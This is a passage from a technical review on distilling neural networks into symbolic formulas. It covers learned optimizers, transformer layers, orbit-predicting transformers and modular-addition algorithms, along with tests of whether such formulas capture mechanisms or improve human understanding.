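In a test on new conditions, with the sea surface 4°C warmer everywhere, the model ran for 20 years without trouble, and its clouds changed in the ways climate scientists expect, with slightly less cloud overall. But no observations exist for such a climate, so the test can show only that the model is stable and plausible. Nobody ran a neural network in the same climate model, so it's unclear whether one would have done better than the formula.

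### Formulas against other replacements

Goldie and colleagues made the broadest controlled comparison. They began with five teachers from reinforcement learning: the loss function LPO, a simple optimizer with eight inputs, the optimizer OPEN in versions with and without memory, and the update rule LPG, which has memory. They distilled teachers into formulas with PySR and into other networks of the same size or with layers half as wide. They also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write new rules that didn't have to imitate the teacher.

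They trained each of the three teachers without memory twice, once on Ant, the walking robot, and once on four MinAtar games. They then tested every replacement on ten tasks, including other robots, balancing a pole and a survival game. They compared the methods on six measures:

- performance on familiar tasks
- performance on new tasks
- the amount of simulated experience needed
- the time needed to find the rule
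- the time needed to run it
- how easy the rule is to interpret, in the researchers' own judgement

Each test used 16 random seeds, but Goldie and colleagues trained each teacher with only one seed. The results therefore account for random variation in training the agents, but not in training the teacher. Another optimizer with the same eight inputs might have been easier or harder to distil.

For each teacher, they used the formula with the lowest error. They found that it consistently worked better than the one PySR's score would have picked. The results were as follows:

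| Teacher | Formula | Another network | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | About as good as the teacher | About as good, sometimes better on new tasks | Worse on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
| Optimizer, 8 inputs | Poor; one returned invalid numbers on new tasks | As bad as the teacher on Ant; smaller networks sometimes lost performance | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory, 20 inputs | Failed; one returned invalid numbers on new tasks | Same size about as good, smaller sometimes worse | Failed |
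| LPG, with memory | Not tried | Better on average on new tasks | Not tried |
| OPEN, with memory | Not tried | Poor | Better than the teacher on new tasks |

LPO was the easiest case for a formula because the search had only two variables, the ratio $r$ and the advantage $A$. The formula for the Ant teacher meets all three of the theory's conditions. The formula for the MinAtar teacher fails the condition that the slope be zero at $r = 1$, because for ordinary advantages it is approximately $A(r-1)/1.74$ near that point. Agents still trained about as well with it as with the network, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to it.

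The formulas for the eight-input optimizer have a more serious flaw, which is that neither can return a negative number as printed. Unless other code shifts the updates afterwards, they can move parameters in only one direction, whatever the gradient is. When the gradient and its running averages are close to zero, the formula from the MinAtar teacher still returns about 0.0015. Over the roughly 187,500 updates it takes to train one of the walking robots, this would add up to about 280. That may be why the formula returned invalid numbers on new tasks.

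With 20 inputs, the search almost gave up. The formula for the Ant teacher is approximately

$$-0.00041 - 0.00014\,c \times \text{noise}$$

where $c$ always lies between 0.76 and 1. The gradient doesn't appear in it at all. One running average affects $c$, but this only makes the random noise slightly larger or smaller. A search that finds no better pattern can always return something close to the teacher's average output.

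The evidence against formulas for optimizers is weaker than it looks in the table. The eight-input teacher trained on Ant had itself failed to learn, which a faithful copy could not have fixed, so only one working teacher had eight inputs. The comparison also favoured o3-mini, because its optimizers used a learning rate tuned separately for each task, including the new ones, and the formulas had no such setting. But o3-mini dates from January 2025, and current models would probably do better. The replacement o3-mini produced for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam, the rule it had started from.

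Goldie and colleagues advise asking a language model for a new rule instead of distilling a formula when there is a good known rule to start from. They also recommend distilling a network with no memory or only a short one into another of the same size, which needs no extra simulation and sometimes improves results on new tasks. For components with many inputs, they see almost no alternative to keeping a network.

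They also conclude that a formula is unlikely to improve performance. This is reasonable for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't fit the halo and Lorenz results, where the formulas did better than the networks on new data. Unlike many physical systems, a learned optimizer may not follow a short law.

### Layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues also tried formulas on a component with far more inputs, the MLP. Each layer of a transformer has an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers, each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and outputs 1,536.

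No formula search can handle so many variables, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. PySR then found a formula for each of the 8 outputs. The researchers replaced the layers one at a time, starting with those whose replacement did the least harm in a separate test.

They compared the formulas with two controls. One kept the original block but compressed its inputs and outputs in the same way, and the other skipped the block. The model's perplexity was 10.79 before any changes, and the table shows how much each method added:

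| Layers changed | Formula | Compression only | Block skipped | Gain in speed with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

For the first few layers, compression alone reduced performance about as much as compression and formula together, so the formula wasn't the main source of the loss. With more layers, the formulas did better than the original blocks working on compressed inputs. Tan and colleagues don't explain this. The formulas may have smoothed out errors that the original blocks passed on to later layers.

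But the formula avoided only about a fifth of the 0.565 drop in performance caused by skipping one block, and it made the model no faster than skipping did. A plain linear map from the 32 numbers to the 8 would have been a useful extra control, since it would also be fast and might work just as well.

Some layers can't be replaced this way. In the second layer, compression raised perplexity by 4.8 but the formula raised it by 1,982, so testing the compression alone would not have revealed the problem.

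Tan and colleagues state that the modified models, with up to seven layers replaced, offer the best trade-offs between speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but their measurements support this only up to four layers. With five layers replaced, the model processes 5,302 tokens (pieces of words) per second at a perplexity of 14.21, while Llama-3.2-1B processes 6,048 at the same perplexity. This comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

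The researchers didn't retrain the rest of the model after replacing the layers. They suggest retraining as a next step, and the Lorenz experiment gives some reason to expect that it would recover part of the loss.

### Formulas for one neighbourhood

When a formula for the whole component loses too much, researchers can use a local one instead. LIME, a widely used method, fits a local linear formula. SLIME, a method by Fong and Motani that is now part of SymTorch, uses symbolic regression, so the local formula can be nonlinear.

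Tan and colleagues compared LIME and SLIME on networks trained on eight standard datasets, at five randomly chosen points in each. Two of the datasets, on house prices and concrete strength, involve predicting a number. SLIME's formula matched the network better than LIME's at all ten points in these two datasets, but at four of them its $R^2$ was negative, which means that a constant would have matched the network better. SLIME was usually better on the other six datasets too. One of the exceptions was a point in a dataset on income, where LIME reproduced the network's probabilities almost exactly and SLIME didn't.

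A local formula can help explain a single prediction, but it can't replace the component, because the system would need a new formula whenever its inputs moved to a different region.

### How often it works

The table below collects results from several studies. Each entry gives the network's score followed by the formula's. For errors, losses and perplexity, lower is better. A dash means there is no comparable score.

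| Component and study | Inputs | Memory | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO by hand, Lu and colleagues | 2 | No | About equal | About equal |
| LPO by PySR, Goldie and colleagues | 2 | No | About equal | Formula equal or slightly better |
| Halo density, Cranmer and colleagues (error) | 3 | No | 0.063 → 0.081 | 0.142 → 0.089 |
| Lorenz system, Tan and colleagues (error) | 3 | No | 8.2 → 12.7 | Formula better |
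| Cloud cover, Grundner and colleagues ($R^2$) | 5 | No | 0.962 → 0.940 | Formula better only with little data for refitting |
| Strength of concrete, Dhar and colleagues ($R^2$) | 8 | No | 0.84 → 0.10, or 0.60 with a smoother teacher | – |
| Simple optimizer, Goldie and colleagues | 8 | No | Formula poor | Formula poor or invalid |
| OPEN, Goldie and colleagues | 20 | No | Formula failed | Formula failed or invalid |
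| One transformer layer, Tan and colleagues (perplexity) | 32 after compression | No | 10.79 → 11.24 | – |
| Raw-gradient optimizer, Zheng and colleagues (loss) | 1 per step | Yes | – | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Three-input optimizer, Zheng and colleagues (loss) | 3 per step | Yes | – | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Congestion control with one tree, Sharan and colleagues (error) | Recent measurements | Yes | 26.3 → 7.3 with random losses, 53.2 → 85.0 with changing capacity | – |

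The cloud-cover network wasn't a teacher, because the formula and the network both learned from the same simulations.

Formulas with two to five inputs mostly did well, and the clearest failures had eight or more. But the number of inputs can't fully explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues' optimizer has three inputs but uses dozens of past values, and it still lost little performance, probably because of its Adam-style inputs.

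Nobody knows how often symbolic distillation works overall, and counting the successes in this table would not give a reliable rate. These are published cases, and researchers are more likely to publish a formula that works. The clearest failures come from Goldie and colleagues, who set out to compare methods, and from Dhar and colleagues, who needed a weak baseline to improve on. Other failures have probably gone unreported. The studies also define success differently, and several tested only one teacher.

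## Testing whether the formula is the mechanism

A distilled formula may match the network's outputs on the sampled inputs, describe the computation inside the network, or state the law of the system the network models, but sometimes it can't do all three.

On the dense halos that Cranmer and colleagues withheld, the formula's average error was 0.053 lower than the network's, so the two sets of predictions must differ by at least that much on average. The formula therefore can't accurately describe the network on those halos.

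### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The network took in the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. Its $R^2$ on new solar systems was above 0.9999. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

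Because the network outputs positions, the researchers trained it further to output the strength of the force on a planet. They used 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. The masses in a system stay the same, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They then drew five samples of 1,000 predictions and ran PySR on each, with the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ as inputs:

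| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\big(\sin(1/\sin(r - 0.24)) + 1.45\big) \,/\, (1/r + m_2)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's $m_1m_2/r^2$. The second, third and fifth don't contain the distance, and their values always lie between 0.54 and 1. The orbits in the training data range in size from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the true force falls by a factor of almost 20,000 over that range.

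These formulas are evidence against the network only if the search could have found Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore replaced the network with a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. For each test point, it used the forces at the two most similar training points. With the same settings, PySR recovered Newton's law from all five samples. To check whether the Sun's enormous mass was the problem, the researchers also trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search returned $m_1/e^r$, which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

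In a broader test, not specific to force, the researchers made 100 small datasets whose targets were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities, and trained a copy of the network on each. If the network relied on those quantities, the copies should have given similar outputs for similar states. Instead, they often gave different outputs for nearly identical states and similar outputs for very different ones.

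Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because all the predictions came from the same network after the same further training. If a function has no short formula, each search will fit the quirks of its own sample and return a different formula. A safer conclusion is that no short law describes the network's force predictions.

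The further training also makes the result harder to interpret, because it tests what the network learns easily rather than what it computes when it predicts orbits. A network may learn only as much as its original task requires. In the same study, networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello were further trained to output the board. They often got it wrong, but the wrong board had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

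### Ellipses or forces

A network could predict orbits without computing any forces, by fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continuing the curve. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In a direct follow-up, Liu and colleagues looked for this kind of curve fitting.

Liu and colleagues first found a flaw in the original network's input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a list of numbers that started out random, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. The best weighted sum of those numbers matched the true coordinate with an $R^2$ of 0.86, which is probably too inaccurate for computing $1/r^2$. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to make the network more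 robust to its own errors.

This improved the forecasts but didn't produce an accurate representation of force. That appeared only when they cut the network's history to two positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, two positions are enough to predict the next one:

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{previous}} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the Sun's pull, where $\vec a$ is the force per unit of mass. Two points don't determine an ellipse without the law of motion, so a network with this short history can't simply continue a curve.

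To find out what each network represented, the researchers used linear probes. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of a network's activations (the numbers its units produce) that equals a chosen quantity. These are the $R^2$ values of the best probes:

| Quantity | History of 2 positions | History of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

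The network with the longer history made better forecasts, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that resembles Kepler's description.

But a probe can find a quantity that the network never uses, a problem Vafa and colleagues had already raised. Both networks contained a fair amount of information about both descriptions. The value of 0.999 is also less surprising than it looks, because the equation above makes the force nearly a weighted sum of three positions. A probe would therefore find it in any activations that contain all three. Since every simulated planet orbited the same fixed sun, the experiment also couldn't test how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe only works for quantities that someone has thought to look for.

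### The same law in other coordinates

The formulas that Tan and colleagues extracted for the chaotic Lorenz system forecast new trajectories better than the network they came from, but they don't look like the true equations:

$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - 2.7z$$

A dot means the rate of change. The search returned three longer formulas in the network's own variables, $u$, $v$ and $w$, including this one:

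$$\dot v = -u(0.34v + 4.46) - (v + 0.53)(0.01w^2 - 16.31) + 8.72w$$

Some of the difference is harmless because it comes only from the choice of variables. The network received ten mixed observations, and its three variables could be any weighted sums of $x$, $y$ and $z$. For example, if $u = x + y$ and $v = x - y$, the single term $xy$ becomes $(u^2 - v^2)/4$, which makes the equation longer without changing the system.

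The choice of variables can't explain all of it, though. No term in the Lorenz equations is a product of more than two variables, and replacing the variables with weighted sums can't change that. The formula above contains $vw^2$, a product of three, and one of the other two formulas has similar terms. These terms must come from errors in the network or in the search. Tan and colleagues say the network failed to capture the dynamics exactly.

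The researchers show, as evidence that the formulas are right in substance, that the trajectories have the Lorenz system's two lobes after conversion to the original variables. They could run a stricter test by converting the formulas too and comparing their coefficients with the Lorenz system's 10, 28 and 2.7, because they mixed the observations themselves. As things stand, the formulas are neither an exact description of the network nor the true law.

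Tan and colleagues describe their study of arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B as an analysis of the function that the model computes, but they examined only its outputs. They asked it questions in words, let it write up to 250 tokens, extracted the final number and fitted formulas to those numbers. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for three of the four tasks, but even if PySR's score had selected it, that would only have shown that the answers were mostly right. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that a language model did arithmetic with a collection of separate rules of thumb. Such a model could give answers that fit the correct formula very well.

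On the fourth task, counting the 1s in a string of six digits, the correct formula wasn't on the front. The selected formula uses only the first four digits. If it describes the model, changing the last two digits should never change the model's answer, which would be easy to check.

### Quantities in disguise

A hidden unit can also encode a simple quantity in a form that a formula search would miss. Suppose the quantity is $g = x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, but the unit outputs $\phi(g)$, where $\phi$ is an irregular increasing function. Later layers can undo the distortion, so the network works just as well. But a search on the unit's output has to find $\phi$ as well as $g$, and $\phi$ may have no short formula.

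Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gets around this by comparing only the directions of gradients. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \phi(g) = \phi'(g)\,\nabla g$$

At any point, $\phi'(g)$ is a single number, so the distortion changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. For example, let $\phi(g) = g^3$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the gradient of $g$ is $(2, 4)$ and the gradient of $g^3$ is $(54, 108)$, which points the same way. The method computes the unit's gradients at many points, rescales them to length 1, and searches for a formula whose rescaled gradients match.

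Wetzel trained six networks to sort points into two classes according to known rules. By his count, the method found the exact form of four rules and good approximations of the other two. In one of the two approximate cases, the rule was $A/B > 1$, where $A = x_1x_2$ and $B$ is a sum of squares, and the search returned $A - B$. Wetzel attributes this to an approximation. But $A/B$ is greater than 1 exactly when $A - B$ is greater than 0, so both rules sort every point in the same way, and no method could determine from the class labels alone which one he had used.

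In a seventh experiment, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ predicted the class equally well, since both were above 1 in one class and below 1 in the other. A formula search on the labels returned $x_1x_2$, while the gradient method showed that the network relied on $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. The two rules agree on the training data, which contain no points where only one product is above 1. If the network's threshold is about 2, the rules would disagree on such a point, for example one with $x_1x_2 = 1.2$ and $x_3x_4 = 0.1$.

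Wetzel concludes that reproducing a network's output is different from interpreting it. His experiment supports a narrower point, because he fitted the rival formula to the labels. A formula fitted to the network's graded output, before it becomes a yes-or-no decision, would probably have included $x_3x_4$. Distilling the graded output is therefore better when it is available.

Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied the method to hidden units. They trained networks to tell whether two measurements came from the same moving particle, which a network can do by computing a quantity that stays constant, such as energy. For a particle on a spring, the search recovered $v^2 + x^2$ from a hidden unit, which is twice the energy. All 12 experiments gave the expected quantity. However, they chose the formula on each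 front that was closest to the known answer, which is impossible when the quantity is unknown. The loss often fell most steeply at the right formula, so an automatic score might have found it in many of the experiments.

The same study shows that what a network learns depends on its training data. A network that compared matrices could have used either the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) or the determinant, and it learned the trace. It learned the determinant only when the matrices in the training data all had the same trace. The gradient method can identify the quantity that a unit carries, but not how the network computes it or what later layers do with it.

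### When the data don't determine the formula

Several formulas may fit the same data about equally well. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked when it is possible at all to identify the true formula. They generated data from known formulas, added random noise, and gave each candidate formula a score called its description length:

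$$\text{description length} \approx \text{misfit} + \tfrac{1}{2}(k+1)\ln N - \ln p$$

Here $k$ is the number of constants in the formula, $N$ is the number of data points, and $p$ is how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the data. Formulas with many operators are less plausible. The formula with the shortest description is the best guess.

The true formula starts at a disadvantage because it is less plausible than a trivial one, such as "the output is always 3". It makes up for this by fitting the data better, but noise makes the difference in fit smaller. Above some noise level, the trivial formula has the shorter description, and then no method can identify the true one from the data alone. With many data points, this level is approximately

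$$s \approx \sqrt{\frac{V N}{2\Delta + (k-1)\ln N}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true formula's values and $\Delta$ is its initial disadvantage in $-\ln p$. With $V = 1$, $k = 3$ and $\Delta = 5$, the limit is a noise level of 2.3 for 100 points and 4.3 for 400 points. Identification can fail at lower levels too, because other wrong formulas may overtake the true one before the trivial formula does. In one of the researchers' examples with 100 points, this began to happen at a noise level of about 0.6, and above 2 the true formula lost on almost every dataset.

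Close to the limit, many formulas have nearly the same description length. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) calls these formulas a Rashomon set and points out that they can give incompatible accounts of the data. Far below the limit, the best formulas all resemble the true one. So if the leading formulas from a search have very different forms, the data probably don't determine which one is correct.

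Accurate prediction doesn't show that a formula is the mechanism. Well above the limit, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues selected formulas that were wrong but predicted new data as well as the noise allowed.

Data generated by a teacher network usually has no random noise, but the network's errors do similar damage if the goal is to find the law of the real system. Generating more rows won't average these errors out, because the network repeats them, and with enough rows the search may start to fit them too. More rows help the search describe the network, but learning more about the real system requires new measurements.

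### One formula, two algorithms

Even a formula that matches a network on every possible input may not describe how the network works. The best-known example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where $8 + 6 = 2$ because the count restarts after 12. There are only 144 pairs of hours, so a researcher can check that a network's outputs always equal $(a + b) \bmod 12$. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks can produce the same outputs in two different ways.

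In the "clock" algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle, with 30° for each hour. To add 8 and 6, it adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network treats the two numbers as points on a circle and finds their midpoint. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at an angle of 210°, and doubling this gives 420°, which is again 2 o'clock.

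The two algorithms differ in how strongly the network favours its answer. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint is 0.87 from the centre for 8 and 6 but only 0.26 for 8 and 3. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. A network that uses midpoints can handle this by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently, but its scores for the correct answer should still depend on how far apart the two numbers are, unlike a clock network's. Researchers can therefore tell the algorithms apart by their scores even when their answers are identical.

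Networks switch abruptly between the algorithms as their width and attention strength change, and they often contain several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how networks learn this task, also reports the pizza algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later disputed how different the two algorithms are. It argued that both are versions of a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders can be enough to identify it. For example, 5 is the only number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at regular intervals, and the groups together single out the answer. In one pizza network, a neuron that responded strongly to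 a number also responded strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. A clock network showed the same kind of pattern.

Both accounts can be right, since one describes the geometry and the other describes a more abstract procedure that both geometries implement. A claim that a formula captures a network's mechanism should therefore include the level of detail at which it holds.

### Rudin's objection

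In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more generally against explaining networks after they are trained. She said such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. For important decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, she wanted people to build models that are readable from the start.

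This objection matters much less when the formula replaces the network. People who train agents with Lu and colleagues' two-line penalty don't run the original network, so differences between the two don't matter to them as long as the penalty works. Distillation is then one way to build the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends, and the remaining question is whether a direct search would have been easier.

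Scientists often want a law of nature rather than an explanation of the network, so they may not count a mismatch between the formula and the network as a failure. When Lemos and colleagues' formula differed from their network, the formula predicted the orbits better.

An explanation can be useful even if it simplifies, as $F = ma$ does. Engineers can measure the drag it leaves out and know when they have to include it. A distilled formula needs a similar record of where it fails, which an average error doesn't provide.

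The objection is strongest when the network stays in use and the formula only explains its decisions, as with the local formulas that SLIME produces. A person refused a loan, for example, could not tell whether the formula describes the decision in their case.

### Tests that can separate the claims

Repeating the work is usually the easiest test. Running the search again on new samples from the same network shows whether the formula depends on which samples were used, as it did for the transformer's forces. Training the network again from different random starting weights shows whether other such networks yield the same formula. Researchers should compare the results as functions, because two formulas that look different may be equal. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because searches that use the same inputs and operators can all make the same mistake.

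One way to test the distillation method is to check whether it recovers a known rule. Zheng and colleagues did this by running their search on the updates made by standard optimizers. It recovered Adam poorly, which is a good reason to distrust the details of their other long formulas. A more complete test is to train a network of the same design on data from a known law and then distil that network, so that the test also includes errors from training. The known rule should be about as complicated as the formula in question. Recovering it would show that the method can find rules of that kind where they exist, but the real network may still not contain one.

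Predictions outside the sampled range are most useful where rival formulas disagree. If a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse, for example, the force law could predict the new path but the formula for the old ellipse could not. Researchers should compare the formula's predictions with both the network and the real system. If the formula reproduces the network's mistakes on new inputs, that is good evidence that it describes the function the network computes. If it matches the real system where the network fails, it is a better candidate for the law governing that system. Neither result shows which algorithm the network uses. In modular addition, even testing every input can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, because they always give the same answers.

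To test a claim about the internal computation, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, but their network with a history of two positions would suit such a test well. A researcher could shift the activations along the direction that the probe associates with force, so that they represent twice the true force. In the simulation's units, a planet at a distance of 1 has a force of 1 per unit of mass, and the time step is 0.2. The predicted position should then move $1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.04$ closer to the sun, according to the equation for the next position. An equally large shift in a random direction would serve as a control.

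If the prediction moves by the right amount at many points, the network almost certainly uses the force. If it doesn't move, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A large shift can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and then a strange output means little. These experiments provide evidence only about the network, which may compute a force law that is wrong about the planets.

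## Whether people understand the design better afterwards

A formula can match a network closely and still be hard to understand. One way to judge whether people understand a design better is to ask what they can do with the formula that they couldn't do with the network. For example, they may be able to predict the effect of a change without running anything, prove that a property holds for every input, spot a fault, or apply an idea to another design.

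### Three formulas put to use

The two-line penalty by Lu and colleagues does well on all four counts. A reader can calculate the ratio at which training begins to bring a bad action back, and can prove in a few lines of calculus that the penalty meets the theory's three conditions. It is just as easy to check for faults, such as a dangerously steep slope. If a bad action with an advantage of −1 has become a hundred times less likely, the objective's slope against the ratio is +99, compared with −1 without the penalty. But the slope is only 0.99 against the logarithm of the action's probability, which an agent's network controls more directly than the probability itself.

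The ideas behind the penalty also apply to other losses. Rollback, for example, helps to describe Jackson and colleagues' later loss, which changes during training. Their result also limits the original idea, because it suggests that rolling back bad actions helps mainly in the early stages.

Readers can predict one failure from the optimizer formula that Zheng and colleagues print. No update can be larger than the current step size, which keeps shrinking. The step sizes add up to about 0.11 over 1,000 steps and 0.17 over 10,000, so the formula will fail on any model whose parameters have to move further than that. The network it was distilled from may not have this fault, because formulas distilled from this kind of network explained only about half the variation in its updates.

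Proving anything about this optimizer is harder. Classical theory for gradient descent with noisy gradients requires step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, and steps that shrink as $t^{-0.835}$ meet both conditions. But the theory assumes updates proportional to the gradient, and a proof would also need the 20 momentum weights, which Zheng and colleagues leave out. They did apply a related formula to a much larger network, although it needed new constants to work well there.

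From the halo formula, a reader can predict that a neighbour well outside the fitted radius will hardly matter. The formula also has a weakness that nobody could have found by reading the network's weights. Every neighbour adds a fixed amount to the sum, whatever its mass, so a finer simulation that divided the same matter among more small halos would give higher predicted densities, and somebody would have to refit the constants. There is little to prove about a formula like this, but its structure carried over to the version based on speeds instead of masses.

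### How readable the formulas are

There is less evidence about how well other people understand such formulas. Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of their learned rules by their own judgement as bad for networks, medium for distilled formulas and good for the rules that o3-mini wrote. They marked distilled formulas down because the search tends to add many constants, which make it hard to see what the formula does. o3-mini also explained each of its proposals in plain words, an advantage that doesn't depend on the form of the rule, since researchers could ask a language model to annotate a distilled formula too.

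The largest survey is by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas and received 334 responses, mostly from people they had reached through research groups and social media. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half of these asked for a formula's output or graph, and half asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stays within bounds as one variable changes. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a simple model to the result:

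$$\text{readability} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sine, and $n_c$ the number of times one such function is applied directly to another. Applying the model to formulas from earlier sections gives these scores:

| Formula | Nodes | Predicted readability |
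|---|---|---|
| Newton's law, $m_1m_2/(r \times r)$ | 7 | 76 |
| Lu and colleagues' penalty for good actions | 17 | 64 |
| $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$, from the orbit transformer | 4 | 58 |
| Zheng and colleagues' printed optimizer | 113 | −59 |

The nested cosines are simpler than Newton's law by the usual count of nodes. The survey model reverses that order, and most readers would probably agree with the model. It gives the optimizer an impossible negative score because the optimizer is far larger than any formula in the survey. The score also exaggerates how hard the optimizer is to understand, since the model counts each of the 20 tanh terms separately, while a person sees one repeated pattern. The model explained only about half the variation even on the survey's own formulas. When Virgolin and colleagues used the model instead of the node count in a formula search, the resulting formulas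 were at least as accurate at the same level of trade-off.

*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* suggests that formulas with as few as 10 or 20 nodes may be hard for readers to follow. Each line of Lu and colleagues' penalty has close to 20 nodes.

In a 2022 competition described in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), search programs produced formulas to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York state. One infectious-disease expert rated from 1 to 5 how much she trusted each formula. The organizers combined her ratings with scores for accuracy and simplicity, and ranked a program called uDSR first. It had found a nearly linear formula for deaths. PySR came sixth of eight. The expert also saw each formula's accuracy and the name of the program, so her trust may not have come from reading the formula.

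*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) reports a study with 23 volunteers who had or were pursuing doctorates. Their judgements agreed better with the edit distance between a recovered equation and the true one than with $R^2$. This is a good reason not to rely on $R^2$ alone, but a learned optimizer has no known true equation from which to calculate the edit distance.

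The most relevant recent study is *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), which covers loans and fraud. The researchers started with equations that multiply together a customer's features, each raised to a power. They cut the equation for loan defaults from 42 features to seven with almost no loss of accuracy, then rewrote it as a verbal rule (predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on) and as two checklists, one with points and one that counts conditions.

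They showed all four versions to 36 people. For every version, at least 92% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affects the prediction, but people found the rule and the checklists easier than the equation. Their preferences depended on their profession:

| | Equation | Verbal rule | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and risk professionals (14) | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| AI researchers (20) | 10% | 18% | 72% |

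The respondents didn't know how accurate each version was. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.10, the loan equation scored 0.885, the verbal rule 0.642, and the checklists 0.329 and 0.300. Most of the AI researchers had therefore chosen a version that had lost most of its predictive power. The results suggest that people can understand an equation and still not want to use it, though the groups are small and Lumadjeng and colleagues call their study exploratory.

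None of these studies compares people who have a formula with people who have only the network. Researchers could test this directly by giving some engineers Lu and colleagues' penalty and others the heat maps of the network, then asking both groups what happens when a good action becomes three times as likely. The engineers with the formula might not do better, because Lu and colleagues worked out what their network did from the heat maps before they wrote the formula. Writing it down did let other people check and reuse the idea.

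### What the rule is and why it works

The main argument that formulas restore understanding is that they connect a machine's design to what people already know. Zheng and colleagues define the interpretability of a learned optimizer as how well its behaviour fits existing knowledge of optimization, or how well practitioners can understand it. Their formula does well by this standard because they can label its parts as momentum, a shrinking step size and a kind of clipping. But by the first half of the definition, an optimizer is less interpretable the more it differs from known ones, even though those differences are what people most want to learn about.

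In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) find a similar problem in the physical sciences. They classified 16 papers on finding equations from data. All 16 treated short equations as interpretable, and only two also required a physical mechanism.

They give the example of a beam fixed at one end and pushed at the other. Suppose a search finds that the displacement $u$ depends on the force $F$ as

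$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

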